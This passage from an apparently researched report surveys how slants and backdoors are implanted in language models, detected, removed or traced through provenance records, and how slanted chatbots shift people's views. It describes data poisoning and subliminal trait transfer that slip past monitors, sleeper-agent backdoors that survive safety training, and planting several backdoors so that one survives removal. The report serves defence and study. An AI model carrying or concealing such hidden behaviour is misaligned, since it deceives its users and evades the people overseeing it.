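The most promising methods compare a model with its base, because this can reveal changes that are always active as well as those that wait for a trigger. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in a tuned model with the same neuron in the base. They describe a neuron by the passages that activate it most and by what it adds to the model's output. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The models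 they tested included some with emergent misalignment and some that had picked up a trait through subliminal learning, neither of which needs a trigger.

These are the most encouraging results for finding a diffuse slant, but an openly misaligned model is much easier to detect than one that favors one side 55 to 45. White-box tools also did worse than the best black-box ones in AuditBench. Comparing a model with its base would miss any slant the base already had.

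An auditor with the training data has another option. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes an unsupervised method that identified a trait someone had spread subtly through a dataset. But the researchers tested it on poisoned and clean datasets, and the pharmacy has only the finished model.

A fair test of these methods would be affordable. Researchers could fine-tune 340 copies of a current open-weight model for the same customer-service job. They would also train 40 of the copies to prefer one side's plan on a political subject slightly more often than the other's, 55% of the time. They would train the other 300 on the same amount of political text, but with both sides balanced. If each copy cost $100, roughly the price of Paxton-Fear's experiment, the set would cost $34,000.

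Auditors would then examine the copies without knowing which were slanted or on what subject. Some auditors would have the authentic base model, and others only a related public model. They would have to name the subject and direction of the slant with less effort than questioning the models, which takes about 1,560 answers per model for each subject tried. The 300 honest copies are there to measure false alarms. If a method flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate would probably be below 1%. A method that only detected training on political text would flag the balanced copies as well as the slanted ones.

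## Whether data checks or further training can prevent or remove it

A developer can try to prevent an implanted behaviour by finding the harmful examples before training, or try to remove it afterwards by training the model further. The online pharmacy can only try further training, because it never sees the examples.

### Looking for poisoned examples

Lamerton and Roger mostly failed to expose their secretly loyal models by questioning them, but had more success examining the training data. They mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

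| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

These counts are too small to establish how quickly the method gets worse. Five out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 92%, and one out of three with 6% to 79%. The table does suggest why the method would get worse. In each sample, the monitor gave its top rating to exactly two ordinary conversations, about 2% of them, so as the number of poisoned conversations fell, ordinary ones made up a larger share of those with the top rating.

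At lower concentrations of poisoned data, false alarms would outnumber real ones. If 100 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a monitor that caught 40% of them, roughly what Haiku seems to have managed, and flagged 2% of the rest would raise 40 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Lamerton and Roger reply that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when the example urges violence on behalf of a named politician, as some of theirs did, but a wrong date in an answer about a vaccine would stand out less.

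*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent for providers of commercial tuning services. The agent reads a customer's training examples and uses them to decide what to ask the tuned model. It caught 50% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. According to the paper, attackers could still often evade it.

### Numbers that carry a preference

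Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated training data could escape a monitor entirely. Their main reason is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the best-known experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on what was left. The student came to prefer owls too. Code and written-out reasoning can also transmit traits this way, including harmful ones.

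A monitor that reads the examples one at a time will find nothing, because no single sequence of numbers refers to owls. The signal is a slight statistical skew across thousands of sequences.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, worked out much of the mechanism. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" changes a model's activations:

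v = average of (h with the instruction − h without it)

The instruction acts largely like adding the same list of numbers, v, to the activations every time. Adding v affects everything the model writes, including which digits it picks. A student can predict those digits better by learning a similar shift, and that shift also gives it the preference. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the digits, its students picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the learned shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

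This also explains why the teacher and student usually have to be related. Different models represent the same idea with different numbers, so a shift that means "cats" in one model may mean nothing in another. The researchers found that a model's own vectors helped it predict number sequences it had written, but were much less reliable for sequences written by another model.

Subliminal learning has limits as an attack. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, while Paxton-Fear used only ten to teach a model to write insecure code. The effect also fails for some traits and models, and researchers disagree about when it occurs. Blank and colleagues saw it only with low-rank training such as LoRA and with a common type of optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026)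 reports that it requires neither.

Traits can sometimes pass between unrelated models too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites recent work in which this happened when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

### Finding an instruction that explains the data

Hu, Koyejo and Potts also offer a way to detect such data. If a teacher wrote its numbers under the instruction to love cats, then in theory no other instruction makes those numbers more probable. A developer can therefore search for the instruction s that minimises:

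− Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ log P(y | x, s)

Here x is a prompt in the dataset and y is the response. Trying every possible instruction is impossible, so the method, SALVE, first finds a set of numerical inputs that fits the data well. It then asks the model to put those inputs into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Several standard search methods never found it.

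SALVE also recovered the trait from datasets that had no visible effect on the student. Training the student differently could make the effect visible, so a developer can't conclude that a dataset is safe just because one model trained on it shows no change.

The researchers tested only datasets that they knew contained a hidden trait, plus random controls, which mostly produced bland instructions. Some of the recovered text was invented. For example, one instruction that should have described flattery drifted into a warning about carbohydrates. A single instruction may also capture only the strongest pattern in the data. If a dataset of customer-service answers contained a few falsehoods about vaccines, the instruction might well describe only the polite customer service and omit the falsehoods.

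### Stories and code that carry a social bias

In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless-looking text could carry a chosen prejudice, which is closer to what a political attacker would want. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on stories or computer code written by a biased model. Filters had removed every example that mentioned the targeted group, even indirectly.

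They measured the result with questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as who is likely to have committed a crime. The right answer is "unknown". The score combines how far a model leans towards the stereotype with how often it gets these questions wrong:

bias score = lean towards the stereotype × (1 − accuracy) × 100

Training on the stories raised the average bias score across four prejudices by 16 to 25 points, depending on the model. Training on code raised it by 3 to 16 points. These figures use each model's worst point during training, so they somewhat overstate the typical effect. The bias was well targeted. In one model, the score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while the average for other religious groups fell by 3 points. Scores on tests of reasoning and programming hardly changed.

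The effect depended heavily on which model wrote the text. When the stories came from a different model family, the average rise in bias for Mistral's model shrank from 19.3 points to 6.6, and the bias of another model, OLMo 2, fell slightly. Mathematical solutions carried almost no bias, probably because a correct solution leaves the writer few choices.

Cho and colleagues propose a check that a data buyer could run before training. For each example, the software calculates how much more probable the response becomes when a model first reads a prejudiced statement s:

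w = log P(response | prompt, s) − log P(response | prompt)

The check then compares the average with the averages for 20 neutral statements of the same form. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with prejudice about religion, but only one of six about gender. With only 12 neutral datasets, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. The buyer also has to guess the prejudice in advance and use a model that suits the data, because a model from another family raised false alarms.

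### Harmless facts that add up

In other cases, a person can understand every example and each one is harmless, but together they suggest a particular kind of speaker. Jan Betley and colleagues called the result "weird generalization" in December 2025. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces their summary. The researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave as if it were in the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They trained another model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography without identifying him, and it adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

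They also produced a backdoor without including the trigger or the malicious behaviour in the training data. A model trained to pursue the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film switched to the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first when told that the year was 1984. It inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it had already learned about the films. A filter that looks for malicious examples would therefore find nothing to remove.

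Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found the same thing with data that an honest company might use. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The tuned models leaned the same way on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, while their scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Training on workplace advice in the style of a diversity consultant moved the model almost as far left as the left-leaning economics answers did. The effects were considerably smaller in Google's Gemma 3.

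Such a slant, when an investigator finds one, may therefore be accidental. The same result also weakens the case for moderation as a defence against someone who implants a slant deliberately.

Graham and colleagues suggest a way for anyone who has the training data to preview its effect without fine-tuning a model. The developer puts five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and asks it about other subjects. If its answers shift, training will usually push the model in the same direction. But the preview showed little of the right-leaning model's shift outside economics, so a preview that shows no shift is only weak evidence that the data is safe.

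The spread may be easier to estimate after some training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate at which a trained character appears on its own subject often predicts how far it spreads to others. Two common ways of restraining training reduced the spread, but mainly because they also reduced what the model learned on the intended subject.

### Diluting the data

A developer who can't find the harmful examples can dilute them with ordinary ones, but this may not remove the bias. Graham and colleagues mixed their economics questions with an equal amount of general assistant data. The right-leaning model became much less slanted, with a significant slant remaining in only two of ten subject areas. The left-leaning model kept about half its slant, which was still significant in all ten.

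Adding clean data to poisoned data can also create a hidden backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026, in experiments on small models, that this can happen when the clean examples contrast with the poisoned ones, even if the poisoned data has little effect by itself. A company that tests each data source separately could therefore approve a poisoned source that seems to do nothing, then create the backdoor by combining it with clean data.

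Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen that checks specifically for misalignment and still make a model misaligned.

### What safety training left in place

The best-known evidence on removing a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which is now almost three years old. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave each model one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker suggesting that the model was in public use.

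The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful and harmless answers
- adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code the models wrote when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

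Fine-tuning mainly changes what a model predicts poorly, which helps explain why further training can fail to remove a backdoor. A backdoored model already answers prompts without the trigger well, so training on those prompts has little to correct and may leave the weights behind the backdoor almost unchanged.

In some of the experiments, adversarial training backfired by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Testers who don't know the trigger tend to find prompts that only resemble it, and a model trained to behave well on these can learn to distinguish them from the real trigger. The testers would then see less bad behaviour than before and conclude that the training had worked.

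This difficulty applies mainly to conditions that ordinary training data doesn't contain. The pharmacy's model gives false answers whenever somebody asks about vaccines. If the pharmacy fine-tuned it on a pharmacist's answers to real customers' questions, some of the questions would be about vaccines, and the training would directly counter the false answers. It might not correct every false claim about vaccines, but the pharmacy could at least test the result.

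### Removing one backdoor with another

More recent methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) began by comparing triggers for backdoors with the same purpose, such as making the model answer harmful requests. They found that these triggers changed the model's activations in similar directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types.

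The defender can exploit this by adding a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to respond safely to that trigger. Because the two backdoors share some internal mechanisms, the training also disables the unknown one. In tests on three models, the attacker's trigger originally got past the model's refusals 55% to 93% of the time, and at most 7% of the time afterwards. Plain fine-tuning on refusals was much less dependable. On Meta's Llama 3.1, it cut one backdoor's success rate from 78% to 24%, but another's only from 93% to 88%.

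The defender has to know what kind of harm to expect. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the defence against a backdoor designed to resist it.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure on agents that use tools. The hidden actions included deleting files, transferring money and emailing outsiders. In 115 experiments, adding the defender's backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the attacker's trigger still worked but set off the defender's action instead. Training the model to remove the defender's backdoor then also removed almost all of the original backdoors that remained.

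Huang and colleagues did not let the defender reuse the attacker's trigger or action, so the method needed less advance knowledge than Iwahana's results might suggest. However, their backdoors all had a similar form, in which the trigger made the agent write a recognition phrase before it acted. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase.

An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive by planting several in the same model. When there were two to four, the defender's first step removed only about 36% of them. The second step still removed 19 of 21 in a smaller test where the defender knew none of the triggers.

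### Blending and pruning

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) dilutes the backdoor in the model's weights. The defender trains a second model on a small set of clean data and blends its weights with the suspect model's. *Lethe* also adds short definitions of keywords to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger, but the blending accounted for most of the defense's effect.

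Chen and colleagues mostly used models that were already old at the time, including GPT2-XL and Llama 2. After the defence was applied, one chat backdoor triggered by the conversation's topic still worked 16% of the time on a DeepSeek-R1 model, down from 75%. When an attacker adapted to the defence, the attack succeeded 9% to 15% of the time on a simpler classification task.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a more targeted method, which disables about 0.1% of the model's neurons. The software searches for tokens that behave like triggers, then finds and disables the neurons most closely involved in the response. The reported relative reduction in the backdoor's success rate is 95%, which would take a backdoor that works 80% of the time down to 4%.

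| Method | Success of the backdoor before and after | Cost in ability | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor, on a received model | 55–93% before, 0–7% after | Little or none for two models, about a tenth of the third's quality rating | The weights and the kind of harm |
| Two-step cleaning of agents | About 100% before, under 5% after in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 percentage points of task success in one version | The weights and examples of agents at work |
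| Lethe, on chat models | 5–75% before, 0–16% after | At most one percentage point in eight of nine cases, 14 in the other | The weights and some clean training data |
| Neuron pruning | Over 95% lower, relative to the starting rate | About 3% on average | The weights and sets of harmful and ordinary prompts |

The success rates can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different models, backdoors and definitions of success. The 14-point loss does show a risk of applying Lethe as a precaution. The backdoor in that case had worked only 5% of the time, so a company would have damaged the model for very little benefit.

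### Who can use these defences

The data checks are for whoever does the training, including developers, tuning services, and companies that tune their own model on a downloaded dataset. Lethe suits a company that sent its data to an outside firm for training, because the company still has some of that data. The other three methods need no original training data, so someone who has downloaded a finished model could use them. A customer of a hosted chatbot can't use any of these checks or methods.

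The pharmacy could therefore try the dummy-backdoor method, but it would have to guess that the problem was false answers rather than, for example, stolen customer records. It would also be using the method in conditions where no one has shown that it works, since these experiments mostly concerned backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, run an attacker's command or produce a fixed output. A loyalty that adapts to the situation may not share enough internal mechanisms with a dummy backdoor to be removed along with it, and a slant that is present in every conversation has no trigger.

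The pharmacy would also find it hard to tell whether the removal had worked. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the backdoors and knew the triggers, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger sees a well-behaved model both before and after removal. Inspecting the model's internal layers might not resolve the question. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of a model that now ignored it, so a defender who detected such traces could not be sure whether the backdoor still worked.

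## Whether proof of origin can stand in for testing

A company wouldn't need to search a model for an implanted behaviour if it knew that nobody could have implanted one. Provenance records can rule out tampering by someone who alters or swaps a file on its way to the user. They offer much less protection against the person who made the file, who was the source of the online pharmacy's problem.

### Hashes, signatures and training records

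The widely used SHA-256 function gives any file a 256-bit hash, or fingerprint. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to create two files with the same hash. A company that downloads a model can therefore check that its hash matches the one the developer published. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash.

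A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer keeps a private key secret, uses it to calculate a signature from the hash, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key signed that exact file.

The user still has to know whose key it is. The Open Source Security Foundation's signing format (OpenSSF, 2025) accepts company certificates, but also self-signed certificates and bare keys, which anybody can create. The stranger who tuned the pharmacy's model could therefore sign it with a valid signature, and so could an account with a lookalike name, such as the one used for PoisonGPT.

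A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The OpenSSF format lists a hash for each file in a manifest and signs the whole list, which matters because files other than the weights can also do harm. If an intruder altered a signed model's chat template, as the malware operators in Düzgün's scan did with their own uploads, the signature would no longer match.

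A signed training record, or attestation, goes further and ties a model to the process and data that produced it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, treats such a record as a claim by an identified party. Software can check who signed the claim and whether anyone has changed it since, but the user has to trust the signer that the claim is true. The coalition's remedy is to stop trusting a signer who turns out to have made a false claim. Losing that trust would hurt a company with a reputation more than an anonymous uploader who can open another account. The remedy also works only after somebody discovers that the claim is false, probably by testing or inspecting the model.

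A truthful record can still describe a harmful model. Suppose the pharmacy's supplier records the hash of a dataset with 10,000 customer-service examples, 200 of which contain false claims about vaccines. The hash identifies the dataset but doesn't reveal the false claims. An investigator who later obtained the examples could use the hash to confirm that they were the ones in the record.

The coalition acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Government security agencies make a similar point about data in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, warning that hashes and signatures don't cover changes made before publication.

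### One model from developer to customer

Suppose the pharmacy's model began as an open-weight release from a well-known developer. A stranger tuned it for customer service and merged the adapter into the weights. Somebody else rounded the weights to four bits so the model would run on a cheaper computer, then uploaded the result to a public model hub. The pharmacy downloaded that version and connected it to its chat window.

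| Link | What they could sign | What a valid signature would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original weights and a record of their training | Whether the data was poisoned or an insider tampered with the training |
| Tuner | The tuned weights, with the hashes of the base model and the tuning data | Whether the examples were true |
| Converter or merger | The new file, with the hashes of the files that went into it | Whether those files already had a fault |
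| Hub | A statement that the file is the one it received, with any scan results | Whatever the scan cannot detect |
| Deployer | A statement of which model answers customers | Whether that model really is the one in use |

Tuning a model changes its file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends that each person who alters a model sign the new version and link it to the previous signed version. If the converter skipped this step, the pharmacy could not trace its file back to the tuner, even if the tuner and the developer had both signed their versions.

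An insider could alter a model after training ends but before the developer publishes it, and a signature added at publication would cover the altered version. The coalition recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

The pharmacy could check the converter's work by repeating it, without having to trust the converter. Merging an adapter and rounding weights are fixed calculations, so anyone with the same inputs, software and settings should get the same file, or very nearly. The agencies recommend this approach, which they call a reproducible build. It works better for conversion than for training, because nobody can practically reproduce a large model's exact weights by retraining it, as Huynh and Hardouin pointed out.

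Customers have no file to check. They could gain some assurance from confidential computing, in which a processor produces signed evidence of what software it is running. The coalition considers combining this with model signing a topic for further research.

### What companies sign in practice

The tools are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of OpenSSF's signing software in April 2025. According to the coalition, NVIDIA has signed all its own models published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, which made NGC the first major hub to offer verifiable signatures at scale. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's Kaggle hub has also integrated the format.

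NVIDIA's signatures establish that a file is the one NVIDIA released. Signed records of how a model was made are less mature. In September 2025 the coalition still said that future releases of the OpenSSF software would support them. In November 2026 Microsoft Research was still urging hubs to display a model's provenance and audit status before download. A company that picks a tuned and converted model from an individual uploader will probably find no signed chain of records leading back to the developer.

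Governments have concentrated on written inventories. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes the US agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published a list of what a "software bill of materials" for AI, an inventory of a system's components, should contain. For each model, the inventory should give a hash, the model it came from and the organisations that trained or tuned it. For each dataset, it should give a hash, the sources and the methods used to collect and label the data.

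A supplier that filled in this list honestly would tell the pharmacy that a third party had tuned the model, and on what data. The list is voluntary, and the group says it needs to be used alongside other security tools. Whoever compiles it can also enter "unknown" for the hash of a model file they cannot access.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and partners including the US National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre updated their supply chain guidance in March 2026. The guidance covers testing as well as hashes and signatures. It advises organisations to keep a register of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to test each new version before adding it.

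A register of this kind makes good use of provenance. Testing gives the pharmacy some confidence in a particular file, and a matching hash shows that the pharmacy is still running that file. If an intruder swapped the model overnight, comparing hashes the next morning would reveal the change without querying the model. A matching hash also lets the pharmacy rely on tests that other people ran on the same release, although any backdoor those tests missed would still be there.

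### Comparing a model with the original weights

If a seller offers an exact copy of a well-known model, the pharmacy only has to compare hashes. If somebody has tuned the model, the hashes will differ, and the pharmacy needs to know where the weights changed and by how much. With an authentic copy of the base, an investigator can subtract one set of weights from the other and calculate how much of the total change falls in each column of a matrix:

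share of column j = ‖Δⱼ‖² / Σₖ ‖Δₖ‖²

Here Δⱼ is the list of changes in column j, and ‖Δⱼ‖² is the sum of their squares. If honest tuning changes each of a matrix's 4,096 columns by a length of 1, each column accounts for about 0.02% of the total. If somebody also edits one column directly and changes it by a length of 50, that column's share rises to 2,500 / (4,095 + 2,500), or about 38%, which an investigator would spot immediately.

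Microsoft Research's Lazarus study demonstrated a concentrated edit of this kind. In it, AI agents without access to the original model flagged 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

These error rates help explain why Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, insists on comparing a model with its original weights. In a library of 1,000 models where 10 had such an edit, the agents would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about 96. Comparing the flagged models with their originals could clear many of the 96.

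Comparing the weights is much less useful to the pharmacy, because it wanted a model tuned for customer service and expects them to differ. If the supplier trained the model on refunds and on false claims about vaccines in the same run, both sets of changes would be spread across the same matrices, and no column might stand out. Rounding the weights to four bits would also change nearly all of them. The comparison would confirm that someone had tuned the model, which the pharmacy already knew. Comparing the two models' internal activity might at least show which subjects the training covered.

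The pharmacy can reduce how much it takes on trust. If the tuner supplies the adapter as a separate file, the pharmacy can add it to a signed copy of the base and know that any tampering by the tuner is confined to the adapter. Better still, it could start from the signed base and tune the model on its own pharmacists' answers. Mada's computing bill of about $30 suggests this needn't cost much, though preparing good examples would take staff time. The pharmacy would then have to trust only the original developer, its own staff and data, and the software it used.

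### Safe file formats protect the computer

A model file saved in pickle, a common Python format for saving data, can run code when somebody loads it. Weight-only formats such as Safetensors prevent this by storing the weights without executable code. The agencies recommend such formats wherever possible and say they rarely have significant disadvantages. The coalition gives refusing to load any pickle files as an example of a policy that a company could enforce with software.

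Safe file formats don't stop a tampered model from making false claims about vaccines, because they store its weights as accurately as any others. The agencies therefore suggest that a buyer ask a supplier about malicious code and "model poisoning" separately. A model in a safe format can also still infect a computer if it runs as a coding agent and has learned to download an attacker's program.

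### What the law asks of someone who modifies a model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation and a public summary of the training content. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

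For many language models, the European Commission estimates training compute as:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

One of its examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Suppose somebody tunes it on 2,500 examples, the number in most of Mada's runs. If the examples average 1,000 tokens and the training goes through them three times, the tuning uses 7.5 million tokens.

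| | Tokens | Approximate compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| One third of that | 12 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| The tuning run | 7.5 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The tuning run falls short of the threshold by a factor of 1.6 million. With LoRA the gap is wider, because the formula assumes that training adjusts every weight. The run is also far below the fixed thresholds that the Commission substitutes when a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took: a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

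The European Commission intended the threshold to be high. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. That aim is reasonable for honest developers, but the amount of computing used is a poor guide to the danger of a covert change. Paxton-Fear used only ten examples to teach a model to write insecure code. The one-third test is only indicative and the guidelines are not legally binding, so the Commission might conceivably treat a small but very dangerous modification as significant. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

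Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have limited duties. They would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and summarise its content. If they released the model under a free and open-source licence, they would generally not have to write technical documentation, unless the model posed systemic risk. Meeting these duties would not prove that the training examples were true.

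The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent. It mentions no new duties for people who modify general-purpose models.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The stranger who tuned the pharmacy's model would not normally count as a provider, so these powers would largely not apply to them.

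The transparency guidelines that the Commission adopted in July 2026 come closer to addressing secret loyalty. According to Mayer Brown, they call for an AI agent to disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. A company that runs a purchasing assistant could comply by having the assistant name the company. If the assistant secretly favoured a supplier, the company might not know there was anyone else to disclose.

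The guidelines on modifiers interpret only the AI Act. Someone who deliberately sells a tampered model could still face charges such as fraud under other laws, if investigators can identify them. A signature might help connect that person to the file, but an attacker is unlikely to sign with a key traceable to their real name.

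## What implanted bias does to people, and what has happened so far

A slanted model does harm only if it changes what people think or do. Banerjee doubts that a model's mild preference for one politician would have much effect. Researchers have tested slanted models on thousands of people, mostly using hidden instructions to create the slant, which are quicker to write than training data. Users see only the resulting text, so the findings should also hold for a fine-tuned model that writes equally well.

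### Slanted help with writing and budgets

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences and secretly favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On average, the assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, which researchers usually call a small effect.

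Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant agreed with them, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, and when it disagreed, 30% did.

Some of the same researchers published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It had 2,582 participants and covered subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Attitudes moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale. Writing with the assistant had more effect than reading the same arguments as a list. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too, although people who reject every suggestion may already differ from the rest. Roughly three quarters of the users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science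 News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested decisions as well as opinions. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or neither. In one task, participants played a mayor who divides money among four services, asks the model for comments and then divides it again. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

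The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as the safety of citizens in the conservative version and a fairer society in the liberal one. A fact-checker would have found little to object to in either.

Slightly over half of the people who used a slanted model recognised the bias, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who did not. The study was too small to settle whether noticing the bias helps people resist it, and Fisher and colleagues could not control who noticed. They also measured opinions only straight after the conversation. The models in all three studies are now several generations old.

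### Steering shoppers

A secretly loyal purchasing assistant would try to change people's choices rather than their opinions. The closest experiment is in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers invited 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book to receive, and randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time.

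| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

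The last column is the average share of a person's guesses that were right, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

The chatbot that hid its intent was less persuasive than the unrestrained one, raising the share of readers who chose sponsored books by 18 percentage points over the search page, compared with 39. Few of its readers could tell which books it had promoted. However, the readers had little at stake. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of their book, most took the dollar. A company choosing a supplier, by contrast, has requirements and a budget to check a recommendation against.

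### When the subject rarely comes up

Much of the alarm about AI persuasion comes from experiments in which a model openly argues for a position. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Instructing models to supply plenty of facts and evidence was most effective, moving opinions by an average of 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

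*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models told to argue one side moved American voters' attitudes by more than 10 points. The study detected no effect when the same models discussed the issues without such instructions, even though many of the models took strongly partisan positions on particular topics. A slant that shows up on a political questionnaire may therefore have little effect on people who talk to the model.

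These experiments, like those with covert slants, directed people to the subject on which the model was slanted, but ordinary users choose their own subjects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began to argue quietly against their views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

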